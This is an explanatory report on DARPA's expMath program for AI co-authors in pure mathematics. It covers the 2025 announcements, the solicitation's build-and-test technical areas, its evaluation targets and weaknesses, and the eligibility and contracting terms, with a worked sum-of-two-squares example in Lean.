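# DARPA's Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) program: announcement, solicitation and progress, 2025–2026

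## How DARPA announced the program, February to May 2025

Exponentiating Mathematics, or expMath, is a three-year program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. The agency is paying university teams to build and test AI systems that can work as co-authors in pure mathematics, which relies on proof and doesn't need a practical application to justify it. Patrick Shafto, a Rutgers University professor and DARPA program manager, leads the program. DARPA first announced it in February 2025, called for proposals at the end of April, and held a kickoff meeting with the chosen teams in March 2026.

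### DARPA and the mathematics it wants to automate

DARPA does little research of its own. A program manager, typically a scientist who joins the agency for a few years, picks a problem and issues a call for proposals, known as a Broad Agency Announcement (BAA). Universities and companies compete for the money, and the winners, whom DARPA calls performers, do the work under the manager's supervision. The program's BAA, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (DARPA, 2025), requires monthly calls, site visits and a meeting of the teams about every six months.

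In the same document, DARPA explains why a military agency should care about pure mathematics. Its mission is to make early investments that "create or prevent technological surprise", and it credits mathematics with the largest surprises. It says mathematics "arguably won World War II" through the atomic bomb, jet propulsion and the breaking of the Enigma cipher, although people in other fields did much of that work. The future payoffs it lists are more concrete, and include effective quantum computing, better climate models, and faster ways to factor semiprimes, which are products of two primes. Much of today's encryption depends on semiprimes being hard to factor.

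The program takes the term "lemma" from mathematics, where it means an intermediate statement proved on the way to a theorem. DARPA also uses the term for propositions and definitions. For example, one proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction uses the lemma that if the square of a whole number is even, so is the number. If the square root of 2 were a fraction p/q in lowest terms, then p² = 2q², so p² would be even and, by the lemma, p would be too. Then p = 2r for some whole number r, which gives q² = 2r², so by the same lemma q would also be even. But then p/q would not be in lowest terms, which is a contradiction. The lemma is not specific to the square root of 2, so it can be used in other proofs.

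DARPA uses the term "decomposition" for finding a set of lemmas that together prove a theorem. In research this can take years, because the mathematician does not know in advance which statements to try, and a promising one may turn out to be false or as hard to prove as the theorem itself.

Formalization means translating mathematics from ordinary language into code that a computer can check. Many mathematicians use the programming language Lean for this, which gives an error if a step does not follow from what came before. Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains that if the checker accepts a colleague's proof, mathematicians can build on it without taking it on faith or following every part of it. Without such a checker, trust can take years to establish. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 of the densest way to stack spheres, and other mathematicians spent over a decade checking it before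 they were satisfied. Shafto, speaking in *Strength in numbers* (2026), called trust a "core bottleneck in mathematics".

Formalization is laborious because mathematicians leave out whatever they expect a colleague to fill in, while Lean requires those details. In a set of talk slides, *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, Shafto (2026) gave the example of a theorem that took 39 definitions and lemmas to formalize, although the entire paper containing it had only 19. DARPA wants software that translates prose into code and code into prose, which it calls "auto(in)formalization".

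### Two notices and a Proposers Day

On Friday, February 7, 2025, DARPA posted special notice DARPA-SN-25-41, for planning purposes only, on SAM.gov, the federal contracting site. Sweetspot's *Future Program*, a summary on a contract-tracking site, states that DARPA was not soliciting proposals and had no obligation to issue a solicitation later. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA introduces expMath program* gave March 31 as the response deadline. Because the notice didn't call for responses, that date was probably an artifact of the listing, perhaps the day it expired.

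In the notice, DARPA gave two reasons for slow progress in mathematics. People have to find useful lemmas by hand, and proving them is slow and prone to error. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem, for example, had a gap that took more than a year to fix. DARPA judged existing AI well short of helping with either task. Programs that translated between prose and code performed poorly and had not yet reached the problems in graduate textbooks. Even in the showcase Lean projects, such as the one on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (about sets of numbers that produce unusually few different sums), people had broken the proofs into lemmas themselves, and the software only helped them organize the lemmas.

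DARPA posted a second notice, DARPA-SN-25-44, on March 25, inviting possible applicants to a Proposers Day, a public meeting about the planned program. The notice repeated the February text almost word for word, as Intelligence Community News' *DARPA to host expMath Proposers Day* shows. The same text remains on the program's web page, DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)*, but by 2026 someone had replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", throughout. The page now describes a wide gap between "state-of-the-art SI capabilities" and pure mathematics.

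The Proposers Day took place on April 23, from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., at DARPA's conference center in Arlington, Virginia, and over Zoom. According to DARPA's *expMath Proposers Day* (2025), the event consisted of presentations by Shafto and DARPA's support offices, followed by questions, and applicants did not have to attend. Foreign nationals could take part in person or online if they filed a form by April 8. DARPA's registration site listed the discussion as suitable for public release.

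DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), which answers applicants' questions in writing, has the same date as the meeting. Applicants repeatedly asked whether fields other than pure mathematics would qualify, including statistics, mathematical physics, theoretical computer science, compilers and software verification. DARPA said no to all of them, explaining that the program was about "Pure math (proof-based)". It gave no figures when asked about costs and the number of teams, but said it had no plan to drop teams partway through. In response to a question about China's DeepSeek, it said applicants could use diverse families of AI systems.

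In two of its answers, DARPA said that evaluations would concentrate on fully automated systems and that it was "not studying collaborative dynamics" between mathematicians and AI. Human subjects would take part only to help establish that the AI is faster than people. The program would therefore measure what the software can do alone, not whether mathematicians do better work with it, which is arguably the relevant question for an AI described as a "co-author".

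### Shafto's case

Shafto justified the program by arguing that mathematics is too slow and that AI as it stood could not fix that. A short introductory video presented mathematicians as working much as they have for centuries, "standing at chalkboards". Shafto said they were enthusiastic about change but were not AI researchers, and expMath was partly meant to get the two communities working on the same problem.

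One of Shafto's slides at the Proposers Day said that o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, "continues to abjectly fail at basic math despite claims of reasoning capabilities". The model works through a problem in steps before answering. The Register, a technology news site, reported the slide that week, and Slashdot repeated the report in *Could a 'Math Genius' AI Co-author Proofs Within Three Years?*

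This was too harsh a description of AI in April 2025. In MIT Technology Review's *What's next for AI and math* (2025), Emily de Oliveira Santos, a mathematician at the University of São Paulo, described giving o1 a topology problem on which the older GPT-4 had got lost within a few lines, and o1 solved it. By June 2025 the best models were scoring around 90% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a test for the top 5% of US high school mathematics students. They did much worse on harder problems. On FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that the research group Epoch AI had commissioned from more than 60 mathematicians, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 19% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 13%. The gap that justified the program was real, but it was in harder mathematics rather than "basic math". Shafto's tone had changed by February 2026, when the slides included the heading "Amazing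 progress in 2025".

### The solicitation, and a scheme DARPA did not use

DARPA's Information Innovation Office (I2O) published the BAA on April 30, a week after the Proposers Day, as HR001125S0010 (misprinted in the FAQ as HR001124S0010). In it, DARPA raised its stated goal from "radically" accelerating mathematics to accelerating it "by orders of magnitude", and accused the technology industry of avoiding the problem of abstraction "in favor of purely statistical approaches".

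expMath was issued as its own BAA, and not as an AI Exploration opportunity. AI Exploration is DARPA's standing scheme for small, quick AI projects. The agency set out the terms in DARPA's *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018): work starts within three months of a call, researchers get 18 months to show that an idea is feasible, and an award may reach $1 million. The scheme was open at the time. *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024) has it running from December 5, 2024 to December 4, 2025, and the text that OrangeSlices AI reproduced from that announcement still promised awards within 90 days.

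| | AI Exploration | expMath |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the call | Short notice under a standing announcement | Its own BAA |
| Length | 18 months | 36 months, in a single period |
| Size of an award | Up to $1 million | No figure in the BAA or FAQ |
| From call to kickoff | About three months | Ten to eleven months |

DARPA thus gave expMath teams twice as long, and took over three times as long to reach the kickoff. Robin Rowe, a former DARPA research scientist who now runs an AI research institute, took the three-year length as a sign of how hard the agency thought the problem was, and told The Register that it was "not normal for DARPA". Three years is long compared with AI Exploration, but DARPA's full programs commonly run for several years, so the length is weaker evidence of difficulty than Rowe suggested. DARPA was also running a smaller mathematics initiative that spring, COMPASS,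 which offered $100,000 to $300,000 for projects of up to a year. COMPASS asked for mathematics that would help with military problems on land, at sea and in the air, the kind of application that expMath excluded.

DARPA followed with a public pitch on May 5, *Math + AI = Tomorrow’s breakthroughs* (2025). It is gentler than the BAA, omits the complaint about the technology industry, and now lists large language models first among the approaches the program would explore. Shafto said success could put powerful mathematical tools "at everyone's fingertips", as computers once did for calculation. DARPA added that expMath might "democratize" advanced mathematics and lead to breakthroughs in cryptography, materials science and fluid dynamics. This does not quite contradict the FAQ, because DARPA expected those benefits to follow from better pure mathematics and did not intend to fund or test for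 them directly.

### Press coverage and reactions

The defense trade press mostly repeated what DARPA had published. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers consider expMath to use artificial intelligence (AI) for fundamentally reshaping mathematics* reworked the February notice and added little except an opening line that gave the goal as "accelerating military technological progress". Reim's *Debrief*, an undated report for Aviation Week, repeated the words "democratize" and "chalkboard" and the example of fluid dynamics, which suggests it came out after DARPA's May 5 article.

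The Register reported the o1 slide and quoted an outside commentator, Rowe, who was the most optimistic person in any of the coverage. "I think we're going to kill it, honestly," Rowe said, and guessed that the job would take less than three years, or perhaps the full three if teams relied on large language models.

Readers on Slashdot were less impressed. One asked how anybody could trust a proof from a system that makes things up. Others replied that this hardly matters in mathematics, since a proof checker will reject any step that does not follow. A third group agreed that machines can easily check a proof, but said that finding one is difficult because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively with the proof's length. These comments were anonymous, but specialists also distinguished between checking proofs and finding them.

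Sergei Gukov, a mathematician at the California Institute of Technology, told MIT Technology Review that a high school problem might take 10 to 40 steps, while a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might take a million lines of computer code. If there are ten possible moves at each step, a proof of 1,000 steps is one path among 10^1000, too many for any computer to search. If 20 lemmas divide the proof into stretches of 50 steps, the search shrinks to 20 × 10^50 paths. That is still far too many to try blindly, but it is smaller by a factor of more than 10^900. This reduction is the best argument for DARPA's emphasis on decomposition, although somebody has to find the right 20 lemmas first.

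Gukov and colleagues had already tried something similar. They trained one model to propose "supermoves", each of which combines many steps into one, and a second model to check whether the supermoves helped. They used these models to show that a proposed counterexample to the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, a 60-year-old problem in algebra, was not a counterexample. Mathematicians had been pursuing that possible disproof for 40 years, and the conjecture itself remained open.

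The other mathematicians in the article doubted that success in competitions would carry over to research. De Oliveira Santos said that olympiad problems reward clever tricks, whereas research is more exploratory and has many more parts. Martin Bridson of Oxford, president of the institute that offers $1 million for each of the Millennium Prize Problems, thought AI was "very far away" from producing anything serious on them. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney, who had worked with Meta on an AI tool for mathematicians, believed that AI could contribute to research-level problems but saw no flood of new theorems. He said that a machine may play Go better than any human and still be unable to invent the game.

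Shafto had already conceded much of this in the introductory video, where he said it was "very unclear that current AI systems can succeed at this task". DARPA treats such uncertainty as a reason to fund research. The doubts about how far AI had to go also soon became outdated. By April 2026, *Strength in numbers* could report that AI models had solved long-standing open questions in recent months.

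The New York Times covered the program in June 2025. The Star's reprint, *Can AI quicken the pace of math discovery?* (2025), presents expMath as an attempt to make up for chatbots' weakness at mathematics, which some people regard as inherent in the technology. Although Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, belonged to a team that was applying for the money, Ellenberg made no promises about breakthroughs. In the excerpt that the university published as *Can A.I. quicken the pace of math discovery?*, Ellenberg expected to learn what different AI methods can do by seeing how well people can get them to produce interesting material. Ellenberg said "We have no intuition yet" about which problems would be hard or easy for them.

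## What the solicitation asked researchers to build and measure

The BAA rests on the hypothesis that "automating abstraction" will speed up mathematics by orders of magnitude. DARPA uses "abstraction" to mean finding lemmas general enough to use in more than one problem, such as the lemma about even squares. These lemmas also shorten later proofs, which is presumably why DARPA hoped to do more than save labor on single problems. It named the same two bottlenecks as in the February notice and wanted a kind of automation for each. "Autodecomposition" would split a problem into lemmas, and auto(in)formalization would translate them between prose and code.

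DARPA criticized AI developers for aiming at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, and for neglecting abstraction. A few mathematicians had published papers with the help of machine learning, including one on knots, but DARPA called their methods "exceptionally manual" and cited a conversation with Alex Davies, a co-author of the knot paper. DARPA's evidence was already becoming outdated. It cited four papers from 2022 and 2023 for its claim about the olympiad, and its newest AI references are from 2024. None of its references covers reasoning models such as o1, which Shafto had criticized at the Proposers Day a week earlier.

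Later results count against DARPA's complaint about "purely statistical approaches". *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) describes a test of AI agents on 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The best agent solved nine, with proofs in Lean, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A much simpler agent, which alternated between a language model writing proofs and Lean checking them, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones. Neither agent relied on a theory of abstraction. But they solved only 2.5% of the problems, and the solution to an isolated problem need not contain a lemma that anyone will reuse.

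DARPA based its national security case mostly on urgency, warning that the country "may not have decades" to deal with problems that have hard mathematics at their core. Besides codes, climate and quantum computers, it listed food security, safer AI algorithms and a theory of cybersecurity. It also wanted AI that can provably keep a product consistent with its written documentation, including legal and manufacturing requirements. This last use is closest to what the program would build, because both depend on turning prose into something a computer can check. In its FAQ, however, DARPA had ruled out applications such as software verification.

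### TA1: building the system

DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. Teams in TA1 build the AI, and teams in TA2 test it. A TA1 system has to take a theorem in ordinary language and do four things:

1. Propose lemmas that would together prove the theorem if they were true. The system may adapt them from earlier work or make up new ones.
2. Translate the lemmas into Lean or a similar language.
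3. Prove them in that language.
4. Translate the proofs back into ordinary language for a mathematician to read.

An error in the second step can go undetected in the third, because Lean checks the code but not whether it matches the meaning of the prose. Shafto listed this first among four challenges for large-scale formalization in his February 2026 slides. The remedy he gave is to derive consequences of the formal theorem and compare them with those mathematicians have stated in words. This works less well for a small lemma deep inside a proof, which may have no counterpart in the literature.

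The third step can also go wrong. In *Lea*, Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026) describe formalization software they built at New York University with expMath money. They warn that an AI-written proof may compile even if it relies on an extra axiom or proves an altered statement, so their software runs a second checker for both faults. A proof that passes may still not express what the author intended, so a mathematician must set the final status, "audited", by hand.

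In the fourth step, the software has to decide what to leave out, because a formal proof contains far more detail than a reader wants. This is the opposite of the difficulty in the second step.

DARPA let applicants choose their technique. Its suggestions included curriculum learning (training on easier material before harder), program synthesis, and language models that call on other software, so its complaint about statistics was not a ban on language models. It also suggested "recursion planning" and cited a 2024 paper on proving theorems recursively, which means sketching a proof with gaps and then treating each gap as a smaller problem of the same kind. Applicants had to explain how their approach would allow "rapid iteration between abstraction and code execution", that is, trying out a lemma in code and revising it quickly. In its *Abstract Instructions and Submission Template*, DARPA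 also required TA1 applicants to say how the approach would scale and generalize.

### TA2: testing it

TA2 teams test the systems every six months, and TA1 teams hand over their software about a month beforehand. According to the FAQ, each side finds its own data, so TA1 teams do not choose the problems used to test their systems. In its May 2025 article, DARPA called developing robust measures at the frontier of mathematics "a key challenge".

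The tests should range from introductory graduate textbooks through advanced books to research papers. DARPA welcomed wide coverage but said that strong proposals would address three fields in particular, each tied to a famous problem. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The Riemann hypothesis (which DARPA misspelled "Reimann") is about prime numbers. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. DARPA suggested an easier and a harder book for each field:

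| Field | Famous problem | Introductory book | Advanced book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial differential equations | Navier–Stokes | Schechter, *Principles of Functional Analysis* | Lemarié-Rieusset, *The Navier–Stokes Problem in the 21st Century* |
| Number theory | Riemann hypothesis | Neukirch, *Algebraic Number Theory* | Cohn, *Advanced Number Theory* |
| Computational complexity | P versus NP | Sipser, *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* | Garey and Johnson, *Computers and Intractability* |

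The systems did not have to solve the three problems, only to handle lemmas from the fields around them. (The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, an AI model made by Alpöge's employer Anthropic, have since posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports.)

Two of these choices are odd. Computational complexity is a branch of theoretical computer science, which DARPA had excluded in the FAQ a week earlier. DARPA apparently accepts complexity because the field works by proof. The labels on the number theory books also look reversed. Neukirch's is a demanding graduate text that many number theorists would probably call harder than Cohn's. A TA2 team that trusted the labels could conclude that a system handles advanced material well when it had only been given the easier book.

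DARPA proposed a test similar to cross-validation, in which a statistician fits a model to part of the data and checks how well it predicts the rest. Evaluators would remove one or more lemmas from a paper. The system would then have to state each missing lemma or an equivalent, formalize it, prove it, and give the proof in ordinary language.

### An illustration of the hidden-lemma test

The following example does not come from the BAA. The theorem is that every prime of the form 4k+1, such as 5, 13 or 17, is a sum of two squares. The evaluators hide the lemma that −1 is a square modulo any such prime p, which means that some whole number x has a square one less than a multiple of p. For p = 13, x = 5 works, since 25 = 26 − 1.

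There are more than p pairs (a, b) of whole numbers from 0 up to the square root of p, rounded down, so two of them give a − xb the same remainder on division by p. Subtracting one pair from the other gives numbers u and v, not both zero, for which u − xv is a multiple of p. Then u² and x²v² leave the same remainder, and because x² + 1 is a multiple of p, so is u² + v². This sum is more than 0 and less than 2p, so it equals p. For 13, the pairs (0, 2) and (3, 0) both give remainder 3. Their difference is (−3, 2), and 9 + 4 = 13.

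A system that sees the theorem and this argument, but not the lemma, first has to work out what is missing. It then has to write the lemma in Lean, for example like this:

```lean
theorem hidden_lemma (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p % 4 = 1) :
    ∃ x : ℤ, (p : ℤ) ∣ x ^ 2 + 1
```

The last line states that p divides x² + 1 for some whole number x. If the system left out the "+ 1", Lean would still accept a proof of the statement, because p divides 0², but the statement would be useless for proving the theorem.

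To prove the correct version, the system could use Wilson's theorem, which states that the product of all the numbers from 1 to p − 1 is −1 modulo p. It would pair each number j in the lower half with p − j. Each pair multiplies to −j² modulo p, and there are 2k pairs, so the minus signs cancel. The whole product is therefore the square of 1 × 2 × … × 2k modulo p, so x can be 1 × 2 × … × 2k. For p = 13, k is 3 and x is 720, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 13. The system then has to explain the proof in a paragraph of prose.

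Grading the answer is hard because DARPA accepts an "equivalent" lemma without defining the term. Any two true theorems are logically equivalent. A narrower definition, that each should follow easily from the other, is still too loose here. If p = a² + b², then dividing a by b modulo p gives a square root of −1, so the theorem implies the hidden lemma in one line. (For 13, dividing 2 by 3 gives 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves remainder 2.) A system could therefore offer the theorem itself as its "lemma" and argue in a circle, and evaluators would need a rule against this. In a similar failure, one of Patel and colleagues' AI agents proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target, and a mathematician had to correct it.

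DARPA's test nevertheless requires more than a typical benchmark. *MathlibLemma* (2026), for example, contains 4,028 small intermediate statements of the kind mathematicians often leave out. Its benchmark supplies each statement and requires only the proof, so a system never has to work out which lemma it needs.

### The targets

By the end of the program, TA1 systems should correctly predict and prove lemmas in 90% of the test problems and reach solutions 100 times faster than a graduate student who repeats the solution by hand. A solution that takes the student 50 hours should take the system 30 minutes. The text gives only these final targets, along with a chart. Applicants had to propose their own milestones for every 12 months.

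A system that proves 90% of single lemmas could have a much lower success rate on whole theorems. If a theorem needs ten lemmas and the system has an independent 90% chance of proving each, it would prove all ten only about 35% of the time. In practice it could do better, because the proof checker would flag failures and the system could try again.

DARPA wanted human subjects, at graduate level or above, because of the speed target. It told TA1 teams to start these studies early, ideally within a year. The BAA sets no limit on computing power, so a team could meet the target partly by running more machines. It is also unclear whether "repeated" means writing out a proof the student has already seen or finding it from scratch. Writing out a known proof is far faster, so the interpretation could change the measured speedup several times over.

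Proving lemmas 100 times faster would speed up mathematics as a whole by much less. If a mathematician spends half the working week finding and proving lemmas, and software makes that half 100 times faster, the same work takes a little over half the time, an overall speedup of about two. For a tenfold speedup, lemmas would have to take up about 91% of the week. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, said at an OpenAI forum in March 2026 that AI already proves lemmas for him when the method is clear and the calculation tedious. This saves time, but the mathematician still chooses the problem and method. A speedup of "orders of magnitude", as DARPA puts it, would probably require systems that work on many problems at once with little supervision, which may be one reason its tests concentrate on fully automated systems.

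Patel and colleagues cite a survey in which 81.7% of students and researchers preferred full or partial human control over formalization, and they designed their software so that a mathematician can step in while it runs. At least one expMath team is therefore building for human intervention, which the program's tests would not measure.

TA2 has a separate target, "precision of estimation per unit of resource". If a system's true success rate is 90%, a test of 100 random problems would typically give an estimate between 84% and 96%. Narrowing that range to between 87% and 93% would take 400 problems, which experts have to prepare and grade. DARPA did not specify whether the resource is money, computing or expert time, but in each case a test is more efficient if it uses problems that reveal a lot about a system and avoids those that every system solves or none does.

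### Memory and discovery

An obvious weakness of the suggested test is that a system may recover a lemma from memory. The lemma about −1 is in many number theory textbooks and in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Two of the six books DARPA suggested came out in 1979 and 1980, so AI developers have had plenty of time to train on them or on texts that repeat their contents.

DARPA anticipated this and required TA2 applicants to include a plan for ensuring that the tests contain lemmas "not in the training set". The condition is sensible but hard to verify, because AI companies seldom publish their training data and a lemma from a new paper may have appeared earlier in different wording. Even specialists miss such cases. In First Proof, mathematicians test AI on problems from their own research. The public models solved only two of the ten problems in the first round, in February 2026, and a nearly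 identical proof of one of those two already existed.

The condition also doesn't cover what a system looks up during the test. Scientific American reported of First Proof's second round that current models are particularly good at finding obscure references. Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, describes a setup for that round in which the models kept no record of the problem and did not search the web. As a result, the models invented some references, although participants had the impression that the models' proofs were more often correct. expMath's evaluators would need similar precautions, especially if they want to reuse problems from one six-monthly round in the next.

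Even when a lemma is new to the system, someone has already chosen the theorem, found a proof and written the argument around the gap. In the example above, the surviving text uses a number x whose square behaves like −1, which nearly reveals the lemma. The test therefore measures how well a system fills a gap much more than whether it could have divided up the problem itself. DARPA's wording lets evaluators remove several lemmas at once, and they could make the test harder by hiding more of the proof. Shafto's slides contain a similar idea for training, "progressive missing value prediction". But if evaluators hid everything except the theorem, a system might find a good proof that uses entirely different lemmas, and they could no longer grade it by comparison with the original.

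Other researchers have tried to avoid these problems. *LemmaBench* (2026) is a regularly updated benchmark of lemmas from recent papers, and it leaves out those already known in the literature. Systems can therefore rely less on memory, but people still chose the lemmas. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), mathematicians supplied ten problems from their own research, and referees graded the AI's answers in June. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five right. The systems had to find whole proofs, but people had picked the problems and already knew the answers.

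Open problems, like those Chaudhuri and colleagues used, are the strongest safeguard against a system recalling a known solution, since there is usually none to recall. But they would not suit DARPA's targets, because a graduate student cannot repeat a proof that nobody has found, which leaves no time to compare with. A low score may also mean only that the problems were very hard. Even a correct solution would leave some of DARPA's aims untested. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a checked proof is not evidence that the result is new or significant. DARPA wanted lemmas that mathematicians would understand and reuse, but the BAA includes no measure of whether they do.

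## Who could apply, on what terms, and by when

DARPA published the BAA on April 30, 2025, giving applicants just under ten weeks to write a proposal, and later added a week. All deadlines were at 5 p.m. Eastern Time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 15, 2025 | Abstracts due (optional) |
| June 25, 2025 | Last day for questions |
| July 15, 2025 | Proposals due (originally July 8) |
| January 1, 2026 | Start date for applicants to assume in their budgets |
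| End of 2028 | End of the single 36-month phase, on that assumption |

An abstract was a two-page outline of the idea with a rough cost estimate. According to DARPA's *A1 Abstract Instructions and Submission Template*, the agency aimed to reply within 30 days, either recommending a full proposal or advising against one. A favorable reply did not guarantee selection. A team that got a discouraging reply could still apply, and reviewers would disregard the earlier comments.

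The abstract was mainly a way to avoid wasted effort, because a full proposal was much longer. DARPA's *P1 Proposal Instructions and Volume I Template* limits the technical part to 15 pages, not counting the statement of work, which can be any length. The separate cost proposal also had no page limit.

A team that sent its abstract on May 15 might not have received a reply until June 14, 24 days before the original deadline. On June 10, DARPA posted a seven-day extension but gave no reason for it.

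### Amendments and misprints

DARPA amended the BAA twice. The first amendment, on May 13, left the deadline at July 8. It probably added a link to the FAQ and a paragraph requiring teams to follow DARPA's approval procedures for research with human subjects. Both are in the June version and missing from the April one, and DARPA listed only the new deadline as a change in June. The April text had no rule on human subjects research, even though the speed target depended on human subjects.

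The documents contain several harmless errors. The June version gives its posting date as March 3, 2025, eight weeks before the original came out, and has "Amendment 2" on the cover but "Amendment 1" on the next page. DARPA's *P2 Proposal Instructions and Volume II Template (Cost)* gives the BAA's number as HR0025S0010, a different misprint from the one in the FAQ. If the documents conflicted, DARPA's rule was that the announcement took precedence over its attachments and websites.

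### Eligibility

Any organization able to do the work, US or foreign, could apply. Foreign participants had to comply with export controls and security regulations, and each team had to identify its non-US members. DARPA encouraged small businesses, historically Black colleges and other minority institutions to apply but reserved none of the work for them because it considered dividing the research that way impractical. Every applicant had to register on SAM.gov, where a new registration takes 7 to 10 business days on average.

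DARPA strongly discouraged two kinds of government-sponsored center from applying: federally funded research and development centers, which include national laboratories such as Oak Ridge, and university-affiliated research centers, which are university laboratories with long-term ties to the military. DARPA bars companies from advising it and doing research for it at the same time, and it extends the ban to these centers because the government relies on them for work that ordinary contractors can't do. A center could win an award only by exception, and it had to prove that it was allowed to apply and state that the private sector could not provide its part of the work.

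DARPA gave little help to applicants who asked about this. One cited "ORNL-unique capabilities" (ORNL is Oak Ridge National Laboratory) and asked how likely an exception was and whether an abstract was worth the effort. DARPA replied that interested centers had to contact the agency before the deadline. Another asked whether a university could include a national laboratory collaborator through a small subaward. DARPA referred the applicant to the BAA, where the restriction also covers subcontractors. The documents also give different deadlines for contacting DARPA. In the proposal template, DARPA told centers to do so before abstracts were due, but under the BAA, centers that skipped the abstract had until the proposal deadline, two months later. The BAA took precedence, but a laboratory that read only the template could have concluded in June that it was too late.

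An organization could apply to both TA1 and TA2, but only in separate proposals, and DARPA would select it for at most one area. This kept teams from evaluating their own software. The limit also applied to subcontractors so, read literally, it barred a university with computer scientists on a TA1 team from having mathematicians on a TA2 team.

DARPA was more flexible about who made up a team, and it set no team size. When an applicant asked about AI experts with little background in mathematics, DARPA said to build a team with both kinds of expertise. Outside specialists could join as consultants, with their pay listed under "other direct costs". DARPA expected TA1 proposals to cover both decomposition and formalization, and would consider a partial solution only if it was exceptional.

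### What the award types mean in practice

DARPA offered procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and "other transactions". Applicants asked for the type they wanted, but the government made the final choice. When one applicant asked whether universities would get grants, DARPA said grants were not available. This is normal for the agency, whose general terms reserve grants for its Young Faculty Awards (DARPA, 2024).

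Under a procurement contract, the government buys research for its own benefit, subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Above a certain value, the applicant normally has to certify its cost data. If the contract reimburses costs, the applicant also needs an accounting system that government auditors consider adequate, or must complete a form describing its system. Universities that regularly do federal research usually have all this in place, but a start-up could need weeks of work to prepare it before any research begins.

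A cooperative agreement is the closest of the available awards to a grant, and probably the most natural choice for a university. DARPA's *Other Transactions Comprehensive Training* (2026) groups it with grants as a way to support work for the general public good. Unlike a grant, it gives the government an active part in the project. In *Attachment P Model Cooperative Agreement*, a template from another solicitation, the government shares responsibility for managing and directing the project. It also reimburses the recipient only after the money is spent, which is harder for a start-up with little cash.

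Other transactions are agreements exempt from much of the usual procurement law. DARPA uses them to work with organizations that seldom do business with the government, though universities and traditional defense contractors are also eligible. An other transaction can be for research, with the same public purpose as a cooperative agreement, or for a prototype that the government wants for its own use. In both types, the team proposes milestones and a payment for each. DARPA preferred fixed prices for prototypes. With a fixed price, a start-up could avoid the accounting requirements of a cost-type contract, but it would have to cover the extra cost if a milestone took more work than planned.

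A team asking for a prototype agreement also had to include a "nontraditional" defense contractor or pay a third of the cost. Roughly, a nontraditional contractor is one that has not worked in the past year on a defense contract subject to the government's full cost accounting standards. Most AI start-ups would qualify. The listing on Grants.gov, the federal grants site, marks cost sharing as "No", which was true for most applicants but not all.

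### The fee and the missing budget

DARPA decided in advance to accept a fee of 6% to 9% of estimated costs on cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, in which the government reimburses the costs and adds a set fee. For a project estimated to cost $2 million, the fee would be between $120,000 and $180,000, and it would not grow if the work actually cost $2.2 million. DARPA expected to save time by not negotiating the fee with each team.

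DARPA left the fields for total funding, award size and number of awards blank on the official listing. It promised only "multiple awards" in the BAA, had no specific number of TA2 awards in mind, and told applicants that budgets should be "commensurate with the scale of the effort". But DARPA named "anticipated award size" as one of the factors behind the fee range, so it presumably had at least a rough figure and chose not to publish it. This may have discouraged teams from asking for the maximum regardless of need, but it also left small teams unable to tell whether their projects were of the right order of magnitude.

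In many programs, DARPA funds several teams for a first phase and continues with only some of them, but it planned no such elimination round for expMath. This made it easier for universities to hire doctoral students, who need several years of support. But it also left DARPA with no scheduled point at which to move money from weak teams to strong ones, in a field where methods can become outdated within months. If DARPA ends a university's cooperative agreement early, it may keep paying for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers for up to two semesters.

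### Publication, security and sharing

The work is unclassified, and DARPA did not expect to restrict the publication of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The government decides whether a project counts as fundamental research. If it doesn't, the team has to change its plans or accept restrictions. Work in pure mathematics should normally qualify, but the BAA has no special provision for a result with immediate security consequences, such as a fast way to factor semiprimes, one of the payoffs DARPA hoped for.

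Before making a cooperative agreement for fundamental research, DARPA reviews the key researchers' professional and financial ties to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It says that race and national origin play no part. A university can often keep its award by agreeing to measures that reduce the risk, but DARPA will not fund a project in some cases, such as when a key researcher belongs to what the US government calls a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". DARPA applies a similar review to other transactions (DARPA, 2025). These rules cover people and institutions, so they don't conflict with the FAQ's permissive answer about DeepSeek, which concerned software.

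DARPA "highly encouraged" but did not require open-source software, and named the Apache and MIT licenses, which let anyone reuse the code, even in commercial products. When judging proposals, DARPA would consider how far a team's intellectual property terms let other mathematicians and AI researchers build on the work. A company that wanted to keep its code private could still apply, but would have a lower chance of selection. Such a company also had to list every restriction in its proposal, because DARPA would otherwise assume unlimited government rights.

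Teams also had to agree to share information with one another. Under the general wording in DARPA's *Associate Contractor Agreements*, each team must sign a written agreement with all the others, keep up a "free and open information network", and exchange proprietary information when the work requires it. If the owner supplied that information in writing and marked it as confidential, the recipient may use it only for expMath and must protect it like its own. DARPA is not a party to these agreements, but the government steps in if teams can't settle a dispute.

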